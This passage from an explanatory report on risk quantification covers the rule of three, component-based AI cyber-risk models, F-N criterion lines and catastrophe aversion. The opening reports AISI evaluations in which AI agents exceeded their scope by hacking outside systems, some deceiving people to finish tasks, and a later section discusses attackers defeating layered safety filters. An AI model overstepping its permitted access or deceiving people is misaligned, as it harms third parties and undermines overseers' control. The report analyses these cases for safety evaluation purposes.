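| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

None of these rates is a frequency for AI in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve unless the agent exceeded its scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outside systems alone. All of this probably raised the rates, although some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

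The count may also be incomplete. AISI discovered the problem because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it is now checking past evaluations for cases it missed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day. A low rate can still mean many incidents. If deployed agents misbehaved a thousandth as often as AISI's did, and people ran them a million times a day, there would be about 80 incidents a day.

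### How much event-free experience a limit needs

A company might hope to show that its model is safe by running it many times without an incident. Suppose an event has probability p in each trial, and n independent trials pass without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make the record only 5% likely:

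(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it means that a short clean record proves little. The five models with no incidents in 44 runs could still have an incident rate of up to about 7%. The 19 unsanctioned actions led to no known harm, but up to about 16% of such actions could still be harmful. Showing that the figure is as low as Surry's 0.4% would take 750 such actions without harm.

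A company would need 30,000 trials without an event to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the figure the NRC uses for core damage. If one event occurred, the company would need about 47,000 trials.

For reactors, 30,000 trials means 30,000 reactor-years, more than the whole world has accumulated. AI developers can collect trials faster because they can run thousands of agents at once. But 30,000 runs without an incident support only a limit of 1 in 10,000 *per run*, which allows 100 incidents a day at a million runs a day. With the same amount of use, supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 per model-year would take 30,000 model-years without an incident, or about 11 trillion runs. The test runs would also have to resemble real use, and the developer could not change the model in the meantime.

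The extinction case shows how hard it is to learn from experience how often an event leads to harm. Suppose that people seriously lost control of an AI system ten times a year, and that this was the only route to extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 5 in 10,000 would then mean that each loss of control had a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone. Showing that the chance was no higher would take 60,000 such events without an extinction, which would take 6,000 years. In the quality-of-life case, the harm is a steady effect on every user, so there is no distinct preceding event to count.

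### Calculating the risk from its parts

When there is too little experience to estimate a risk directly, an analyst can build the estimate from its parts, as in a PRA. The research organisation SaferAI has tried this for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to cyberattacks.

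They began by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. They discarded combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical, favoured those with a record of past attacks, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Nine remained:

- email fraud by amateurs
- data theft with purchased passwords
- the sale of stolen access to other criminals
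- attacks that overload a website
- ransomware against small firms
- ransomware against large firms
- sabotage of small infrastructure sites
- sabotage of large infrastructure sites
- espionage by the most capable states

The second step was to divide each scenario into factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per successful attack

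The team calculated the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack. They took up to 14 stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every stage included in the scenario. They estimated each stage's probability assuming the previous one had succeeded, much as an engineer does along one path of an event tree.

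Next came a baseline without AI. In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. The team assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed at a cost of about $0.8 million each:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These inputs are much rougher than the failure rates of pumps. The loss per attack includes an average ransom of $165,000, because the team assumed that 30% of victims pay $550,000. Security companies' own figures for the average payment, across firms of all sizes, ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which reviews 27 estimates, notes that vendors have a commercial reason to inflate their estimates. As a check, Murray and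 colleagues scaled their ransom figure to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, had reported $813 million for 2024.

The fourth step was to find indicators of how much AI could help. The team chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks built on real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the attacks depend on. Somebody then has to convert the benchmark scores into a number of attackers or a probability of success.

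No data exist for that conversion, so the fifth step relied on experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites as a precedent the NRC's use of expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely a certain type of attacker would be to complete one stage of an attack with an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave final estimates.

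The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario for small firms, which required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario to compare them with the real ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

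The last step combined the estimates by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues publish detailed figures for the simulated experts' version of the small-firm scenario. The table gives the most likely value for each quantity, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

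| | Baseline without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that can solve every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Total yearly loss | $102m | $103m ($8.8m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

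For the AI of late 2025, the top of the range for the total is about 200 times the bottom. AI may still have made a difference even though the most likely total is almost the same as the baseline. The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, whereas the total's distribution has a long upper tail, so its average is well above its most likely value. The human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

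The percentiles describe uncertainty about the *average* yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. SaferAI wants to make statements such as "there is a 5% chance of more than $2 billion of damage in a year". To do that, it would also have to model rare and extreme attacks, which Murray and colleagues leave to future work.

The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because the team selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The estimate fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts said this was because current AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. However, part of the fall is an artefact, because they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using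 the exact figures for decisions.

These models estimate the final harm, in money lost, so they resemble a limit on deaths more than a limit on core damage. Their closest equivalent to core damage is a successful attack, and the ransomware baseline already includes 128 of those a year.

### Whether to ask experts for the total

After SaferAI published its method, one critic asked whether dividing the question into parts improves the answer. The alternative is to show cybersecurity experts an AI model and ask them directly how much damage they expect in a year. They could draw on much more than two benchmark scores and allow for reactions that simply multiplying the parts together leaves out. Suppose AI doubled the success rate in the ransomware scenario to 12.8%. Multiplying the parts would give losses of about $205 million. But higher profits might attract twice as many groups and raise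 losses to $410 million, or worried firms might improve their defences until losses fell back to $102 million. The critic thinks getting such reactions right matters more than carefully estimating each stage of an attack.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give only a total may each have a different scenario in mind. They cited older research that supports splitting questions up, but accepted that it may not apply to AI. They also argued that a detailed model shows defenders where the risk comes from and which stage of an attack to work on. The critic did not think easy agreement was a good reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the parts, and the method hides that disagreement.

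The critic has the better argument about the total. SaferAI's nine experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, and these change when criminals and defenders react to each other. SaferAI's researchers say the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static. They would like to ask for totals as well and use the answers to correct the detailed models, but have lacked the time and money. They have not yet tested the models against actual losses.

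GovAI's study of worms built a model from parts and also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters for the overall risk if the ability to write elite exploits became widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Both approaches pointed to billions of dollars in extra damage, but they were not independent, because an interim version of the report had informed the survey. The survey was also only a pilot, and GovAI ran it in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

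### Estimating in bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give up precision to cover more risks. An assessor works systematically through aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces how each could harm society, rather than starting from a short list of attacks. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, for example one order of magnitude wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

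Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than point estimates when the plausible values differ by a factor of 200, but they are too coarse for some of a regulator's work. In the invented reactor, longer diesel repairs raised the core damage frequency from 39.5 to 45.2 per million reactor-years. Both figures fall in the band from 10 to 100 per million, so an assessor who used bands would see no change. An AI company could likewise weaken its safeguards several times without moving its model into a higher band. Bands are more useful for deciding which of two risks of very different sizes to deal with first.

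### What reactor engineers have to work with

A commercial reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so its operators can use past failures to predict future ones. AI developers replace or retrain their models within months, so a judgement about their safety can quickly go out of date. AISI, for example, allowed its test agents onto the internet because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

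Engineers also have failure data for pumps, generators and other components, but nobody has such data for the parts inside an AI model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers fit billions or trillions of numbers to data and have no complete blueprint of the result, so an analyst can't divide the model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An analyst could build a fault tree from the filters and monitoring around a model, which are easier to test separately.

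But such safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, while a reactor PRA mostly covers accidental events. Suppose a company uses two filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. If half the tricks that defeat one filter also defeat the other, 1 in 200 gets past both. An attacker can also keep trying, and even at 1 in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Criminals change their methods too. Murray and colleagues note that a ransomware group once known for stealing and encrypting its victims' data now increasingly just steals it, so a model of its attacks soon needs revising. An AI agent can create a similar problem without any human attacker. AISI's agents, for example, kept looking for ways to finish their task, some of which involved deceiving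 people.

Reactor regulators combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable. So do the other industries that Touzet and colleagues studied: aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to do the same, but they think today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees of this kind, and they call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

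## Plotting accident frequency against number of deaths

A limit on core damage is the same for every meltdown, however many people it would kill. The F-N curve, which planners use for chemical plants, accounts for the number of deaths by plotting the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying by ten, so a fire that kills two people and a gas cloud that kills a thousand can appear on the same graph.

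### Building the curve

Suppose an invented chemical plant can have four kinds of fatal accident. An analyst has estimated how often each would happen and how many neighbours it would kill. To find F, the analyst starts with the largest accident and adds the frequencies on the way down:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Times per million years | N or more deaths, times per million years (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
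| Toxic cloud reaches the town | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Explosion | 40 | 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Large fire | 10 | 40 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Small fire | 2 | 250 | 50 + 250 = 300 |

On the graph this is a staircase that descends to the right. It stands at 300 per million years up to two deaths, drops to 50 between three and ten deaths, and reaches zero after 200. The heights of the steps, added up for every N from 1 to 200, give the expected deaths:

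(2 × 300) + (8 × 50) + (30 × 10) + (160 × 1) = 1,460 per million years, or about 0.0015 a year

This works because an accident that kills 40 people appears in the sum 40 times, once for each N from 1 to 40.

*Better science does not make decisions easier* (Ale, 2014), which looks back on almost forty years in Dutch risk analysis, explains why the government wanted the frequencies added up. Analysts can't model every possible leak, so they choose a few scenarios to represent all of them, and a plot of the separate scenarios depends heavily on that choice. Suppose the analyst replaced the plant's single explosion with three, which kill 35, 40 and 45 people and each happen 3 times per million years. On a plot of separate accidents, each explosion would look three times rarer than the original one. On the F-N curve, the frequency of accidents that kill 35 people or more would still be 10 per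 million years.

To turn the graph into a limit, a regulator draws a criterion line on it and treats a curve that rises above the line as intolerable. The usual equation is:

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

The constant C is the height of the line at N = 1, which is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill anyone. The slope a determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer if a is 1, and a hundred times rarer if a is 2. The steeper slope expresses catastrophe aversion.

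### From reactor sites to town planning

The British engineer F. R. Farmer published an early graph of this kind in 1967, as a way to decide where to build reactors. Unlike an F-N curve, it had the radioactivity released, in curies, on the horizontal axis and the number of years between releases on the vertical axis (Momal, 2014, *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*). Farmer began with a line of slope 1 and then proposed a steeper one. Momal's formula for the second line implies a slope of about 1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 30 times rarer.

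WASH-1400 used curves of accident frequency against number of deaths to compare reactors with other disasters. The curve for reactors was far below the rest, and supporters of nuclear power used the chart to argue that their opponents were irrational. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the field, reports two objections. Psychologists replied that people also care whether they chose a risk and whether anyone controls it, so a lower curve does not make a danger acceptable. Other critics noted that the curves for ordinary disasters came from records, while the reactor curve came from calculations that nobody had been able to test. Putting both kinds of curve on one chart makes them look equally reliable. The second objection also applies to a chart that compares AI with air crashes.

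Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then commissioned a study, published in 1978, of the danger to residents around Canvey Island. The Dutch followed with the COVO study, in which the consultants Cremer and Warner analysed six industrial installations near Rotterdam. Ale recalls that industry and government argued at length over the inputs. Even after everyone had tried to make the estimates realistic, the potential for disaster was high compared with, for example, that of Dutch floods. Industry did not want the public to know this, and the societal risk results stayed secret for about five years. By then, Dutch companies had to calculate such risks and publish them.

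A Dutch study of liquefied petroleum gas, finished in 1983, reported three measures of risk: expected deaths, the risk to a person at a given place, and the chance of an accident killing a given number of people. The researchers declined to judge whether the risks were acceptable. In 2004, a government decree on industrial sites based its criteria on the second and third measures.

### Three lines and their legal force

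Britain, Hong Kong and the Netherlands have all published criteria for single industrial sites, but the limits are far apart. The table compares them with the invented plant, in accidents per million years:

| | Line | 10 or more deaths | 40 or more deaths | 200 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented plant | | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Britain | 0.01 / N | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| Hong Kong, upper line | 0.001 / N | 100 | 25 | 5 |
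| Netherlands | 0.001 / N² | 10 | 0.6 | 0.025 |

The plant's curve is well below the British line and stays below Hong Kong's upper line at every number of deaths. It is above the Dutch line at two deaths and at five or more, and at 200 deaths it is 40 times the Dutch limit.

The British line is based on a single point from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which HSE proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Inspectors of major chemical sites later worked from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which assumes a line of slope 1 through that point, so C is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The line had little legal force, because HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements where societal risk was the only problem. It asked operators to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. HSE has since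 withdrawn the COMAH guidance, but it still publishes *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* as the approach its inspectors use. The consultants Burnup and Smith describe that document as widely used in industry.

The Dutch line is strict, but TU Delft describes it as a reference value. An authority can approve a site above the line if it gives reasons, and it also has to justify the risk from a site below the line.

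Hong Kong has an upper and a lower line, with a zone between them. The Hong Kong Planning Department's guidelines also include a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which extends down to a frequency of one in a billion years, to rule out major disasters. Hung and Lee (2020), in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, explain that the present lines date from 1993 and that a government committee uses them administratively for sites with large stores of dangerous material. The lines also apply to projects that need an environmental permit, for which a risk assessment is legally required.

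Hong Kong's airport lost a permit because of that requirement. Analysts assessing a new aviation fuel depot had identified the sudden loss of a full tank as a possible accident, but judged it so unlikely that they did not calculate the risk. The operator of a nearby steel mill took the environmental regulator to court and lost twice, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit. The dispute was about an accident missing from the calculation, so nobody had to show that the depot's curve crossed a line.

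### As low as reasonably practicable

A plant below the upper line may still have to become safer. HSE divides risks into three zones. Above the upper boundary, a risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Below the lower boundary, it is broadly acceptable, and up-to-date good practice is usually enough. Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For societal risk, HSE's guidance assumed that the lower boundary was a hundredth of the upper one, so the invented plant would fall in the middle zone.

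The duty to reduce risk is part of British law, though the line on the F-N plot is not. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator whose risk falls in the middle zone has to explain what more it could do and why it has not done it. Expense justifies leaving a measure out only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

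Suppose the operator of the invented plant could prevent the toxic cloud with equipment that absorbs escaping gas. This would avoid 200 deaths × 1 in a million = 0.0002 expected deaths a year, or 0.006 over 30 years. In its guidance, HSE valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £9,900, before any savings on damage and clean-up. If the equipment cost £9,000, the operator would have to buy it. The operator might have to spend considerably more, because HSE expects the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit to rise from 1 as the risk approaches the intolerable level. HSE mentions a suggested maximum ratio of 10, which would limit the required spending to £99,000, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how the ratio should rise.

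### Judging a system by its worst point

The ALARP calculation uses expected deaths, whereas the criterion line uses something else. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A system fails if its curve is above the line at any value of N, so the verdict depends entirely on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line:

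v = the largest value of F(N) ÷ (C / Nᵃ)

The system passes if v is no more than 1, and the rest of the curve makes no difference.

Take a line with C = 0.001 and slope 1, and compare two systems. A gas depot can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 1.1 times in 100,000 years. The line allows 1 in 100,000, so v is 1.1 and the depot fails. A chemical works can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve lies exactly on the line all the way, so it passes. Their expected deaths per year are:

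- depot: 100 × 0.000011 = 0.0011
- works: 0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0075

The regulator has rejected the depot and accepted a works that will kill nearly seven times as many people on average. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* makes the same comparison with a line ten times higher and a depot exactly on it. The difference there is 7.5 times.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator judges two systems together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses a line of 1/N. One system kills ten people once every ten years, and the other kills 100 people once a century. Both are exactly on the line, so v is 1 for each. If the regulator doubles the limit to 2/N for the pair, the pair should also be exactly on it. But the combined frequency of accidents that kill ten or more is 0.11 per year against a limit of 0.2, so v is only 0.55.

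An owner could exploit this to get two intolerable plants approved by presenting them as one site with a double allowance. If both systems had accidents 50% more often, each would fail on its own with a v of 1.5, but together they would pass with 0.83.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. Someone first decides how bad an accident with n deaths is, which is its disutility u(n). The analyst multiplies this by the frequency f(n) of accidents with exactly n deaths and adds the results:

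D = f(1)u(1) + f(2)u(2) + f(3)u(3) + …

If every death counts the same, u(n) is n and D is the expected number of deaths. A regulator who is especially worried about large accidents can give them a higher u(n). Either way, every accident affects the result, and two systems exactly at their limits are still exactly at the limit when added together.

The best defence of criterion lines is that they are a quick way to sort sites. A full risk assessment takes time and expertise, so HSE developed rough methods that inspectors could apply to many sites. One method starts from the largest number of people an accident could kill and how often that accident would happen. Inspectors used the result to decide how thorough an assessment to demand. To judge whether an operator had done enough, HSE preferred to use expected deaths, partly because research had questioned the extra weight its other measure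 gave to large accidents.

That defence holds as long as a line only triggers a closer look. The depot that misses by 10% then gets a proper assessment, and the works that passes still has to reduce its risk because it is in the middle zone. The defence does not cover using a line to refuse permission outright or to choose between two designs, the decisions where a clear line is most tempting.

### What an F-N curve for AI would need

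In the invented AI extinction case, the frequency is about 5 in 10,000 per year for any number of deaths up to 8 billion, so the curve is flat. It meets Hong Kong's upper line at two deaths and the British line at 20. Above 1,000 deaths, it is 500,000 times higher than Hong Kong's cut-off allows. The invented quality-of-life case involves no deaths, so it has no curve.

A real AI system would be much harder to plot, because the analyst has to decide which deaths to attribute to it. When a storage tank explodes, the cause of the deaths around it is rarely in doubt. If a chatbot helps a terrorist, the deaths attributable to AI are those that would not have happened without its help. The analyst therefore needs one curve with the chatbot and another without it, and has to subtract the second from the first.

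The difference between the F-N curves with and without AI may not be an F-N curve. Suppose terrorists attack once in 100 years, and AI help raises the death toll from ten to 100. The frequency of attacks that kill ten or more stays the same, but the frequency of attacks that kill 100 or more rises from zero to 1 in 100 per year. The difference is therefore larger at 100 deaths than at ten, whereas an F-N curve can never rise to the right. A regulator could compare the whole curve with the line instead, but would then hold the AI company responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway.

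A criterion line also needs a system with a clear boundary. The Hong Kong Government's *Guidance Note on Quantitative Risk Assessment Study for Hydrogen Installations* (2024) requires the analyst of a hydrogen filling station to state whether leaks from vehicles and deliveries count, and to study an area at least 200 metres beyond the site. It counts residents, pedestrians and people in road traffic as potential victims, but not the station's workers or customers. For AI, the system might be one model, the model with its safeguards, every product built on it, or everything a company runs. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count deaths among users or only among other people.

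The limit would have to suit the size of that system. With C = 0.001, the limit allows a site one fatal accident in 1,000 years. A chatbot with 100 million users that caused one death a year would have 1,000 times the allowed frequency, although the average user's risk would be only one in 100 million a year. AI does not need the same limit as a chemical plant. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, argues against uniform societal limits because they should differ where reducing risk is unusually cheap or expensive.

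Finally, if every model had its own line, the total risk could grow with each release, and a company could gain a second allowance by splitting one product in two. Dutch engineers have a method for sharing out a national limit. TU Delft describes a proposal that the expected yearly deaths from an activity across the whole country, plus k standard deviations, should not exceed 100β. The factor β is smaller for dangers that people have not chosen. Divided among m independent sites, with a slope of 2, this gives each site:

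C = (100β / (k√m))²

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the value for the Dutch line. If ten AI developers shared the same national limit, each would get a C of 0.1. With 100 developers, each would get 0.01, so a developer could exceed its limit because competitors had entered the market.

The formula assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. That is reasonable for chemical plants in different towns, but AI models can share training data, software and weaknesses, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. Suppose one flaw caused ten models to kill 100 people each on the same day. The public would see one disaster with 1,000 deaths, but ten separate curves that each ended at 100 deaths would not show it. A limit line of slope 2 allows a disaster of that size only a hundredth as often as one with 100 deaths.

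## Deciding how much worse one large accident is than many small ones

Under the British line, a site is allowed to have accidents that kill 1,000 or more people a thousandth as often as accidents that kill anyone, compared with only a millionth as often under the Dutch line. The difference comes from the slope, which expresses how much worse the regulator thinks one large accident is than many small ones.

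### What slopes of 1 and 2 imply

Suppose several sites can each have only one kind of accident, and each site just meets a line with C = 0.001:

| Deaths per accident | Slope 1: accidents allowed per million years | Slope 1: expected deaths per million years | Slope 2: accidents allowed per million years | Slope 2: expected deaths per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
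| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

A criterion line with a slope of 1 allows the same expected deaths from accidents of every size, so TU Delft calls this slope risk neutral. With a slope of 2, the regulator treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as seriously as a million accidents that kill one person each, so each death in the large accident counts as much as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Most criterion lines have slopes between 1 and 2, according to Jongejan.

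The slope has this simple meaning only for sites with one kind of accident. Evans and Verlander pointed out that at other sites, whether the risk is judged tolerable depends on a single point on the F-N curve rather than on the total harm.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion without using a line. It compares risks that have the same expected number of deaths but differ in how widely the possible death tolls spread around that number. A person who prefers the narrower spread is catastrophe averse, one who prefers the wider spread is catastrophe accepting, and one who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral.

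Their example is the American President and Vice President, who avoid travelling together. Suppose one flight in 1,000 crashes and kills everyone on board. If the two leaders shared a plane on a million trips, both would die on about 1,000 of them. If they took separate planes, exactly one would die on about 1,998 trips and both would die on one. The expected number of deaths is 2,000 either way, but deaths per trip vary more when they share a plane, and there are more trips on which nobody dies.

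Formally, a distribution of deaths d is more catastrophic than another distribution d′ if, for every concave function f (one whose graph never bends upwards):

E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)]

With the square root as f, the shared plane scores about 0.0014 per trip and the separate planes about 0.0020. Under the definition, one risk ranks above another only if every concave function gives the same order, so some pairs of risks can't be ranked. The ranking also depends on the whole range of outcomes, while a planner who only wanted to limit the worst case would ignore the rest.

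### What people choose in experiments

Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. The NRC wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the experiments and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

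One of the mixed results comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both programmes have an expected toll of 400 deaths, but 78% of people chose the second, which has the wider spread of outcomes. When the programmes were described by the number of people saved instead, 72% chose the certain outcome. In a later experiment that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome. A regulator could therefore use these results to support almost any slope.

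Researchers got a clearer result when they asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Views about responsibility may partly explain this. In a separate road safety study, participants said they would hold a planner accountable for repeated small accidents but regarded a rare large one as bad luck.

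Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance may instead show a preference for fairness. In one problem, 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer has enough serum to reduce everyone's risk to 10%, or to reduce it to 5% for the 50 people in the north and leave the 50 in the south at 15%. Ten people would die on average either way. All but one of 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses give a slightly wider spread of deaths. But the variance is only slightly higher, at 9 compared with 8.75, and the participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views on which option was fairer. Probably few of them were thinking about the spread.

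The evidence on the other side has similar problems. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether a group of 100 people should sacrifice one unidentified member or let everyone face a separate 1 in 100 risk of death. The separate risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants approved of the sacrifice. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the separate risks.

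Officials may be more catastrophe averse than the public. A study of 22 senior French administrators found strong aversion, though they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. In Sweden, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with a single death, while public administrators were split about evenly between preventing small accidents and large ones. Momal asked staff at France's nuclear safety institute how far the probability of an accident would have to fall to halve its risk. At least 70% of the 37 questionnaires showed some aversion, and it was stronger for the larger of two accidents. But respondents found the question extremely difficult, and many seem to have answered with a simple formula.

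How people weigh large accidents against small ones also depends on the type of danger. A study of electricity generation found catastrophe aversion towards nuclear accidents, which many people dread. Rheinberger's study of road accidents found the opposite. He estimated that participants treated an accident with six deaths as about 4.5 times as bad as an accident with one.

These experiments all used hypothetical accidents, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. In the few with larger numbers, people may have accepted catastrophes because they could not grasp the difference between 5,000 deaths and 20,000. The experiments therefore give little support for a slope of 2, but they don't show that regulators should use a slope below 1 either.

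### Whether large accidents should count for more

Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares four risks to a group of 1,000 people. Each has one expected death:

| Risk | Largest possible number of deaths | Chance of three or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two people each face a 1 in 2 risk | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone faces a separate 1 in 1,000 risk | 1,000 | about 8% |
| A chemical is probably safe, but has a 10% chance of giving everyone a 1 in 100 risk | 1,000 | about 10% |
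| There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Giving everyone a small risk seems fairer than giving two people a very large one, but it also makes it possible for more than two people to die. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that this conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe is general. If planners always prefer to share risk more equally, and judge outcomes only by the number of deaths, they must also prefer a wider spread in the number of deaths, so they can't be catastrophe averse.

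A planner can avoid the contradiction by judging outcomes on more than the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) treats fair risks beforehand and fair outcomes afterwards as separate goals alongside saving lives. This lets a planner value fairness and still dislike catastrophes. The two goals may still conflict in some cases, and the planner must then decide how many expected deaths to accept for the sake of each.

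Another objection to catastrophe aversion is moral, because it gives more weight to a person's life when many others die in the same accident. If a regulator weighs an accident by the square of its deaths, reducing the toll from 100 to 99 is worth 100² − 99² = 199 units, while saving the only victim of a small accident is worth 1. A rescuer would then have a much stronger reason to save someone in the large accident, although the danger and the benefit to that person are the same. Linnerooth-Bayer suggests that people may instead dislike having a single event decide everyone's fate, especially when they have no control over it. She thinks this is easier to defend ethically, but standard expected utility theory excludes it because value in that theory depends only on outcomes.

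In some cases a shared fate seems better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that all survive and a 1 in 4 chance that all die. Each person's risk is 1 in 4 either way, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will mourn the others. This is a good reason for a family to accept the risk of all dying together. It is a much weaker reason for a town, because a disaster that killed all its residents would still leave relatives and friends elsewhere to mourn them.

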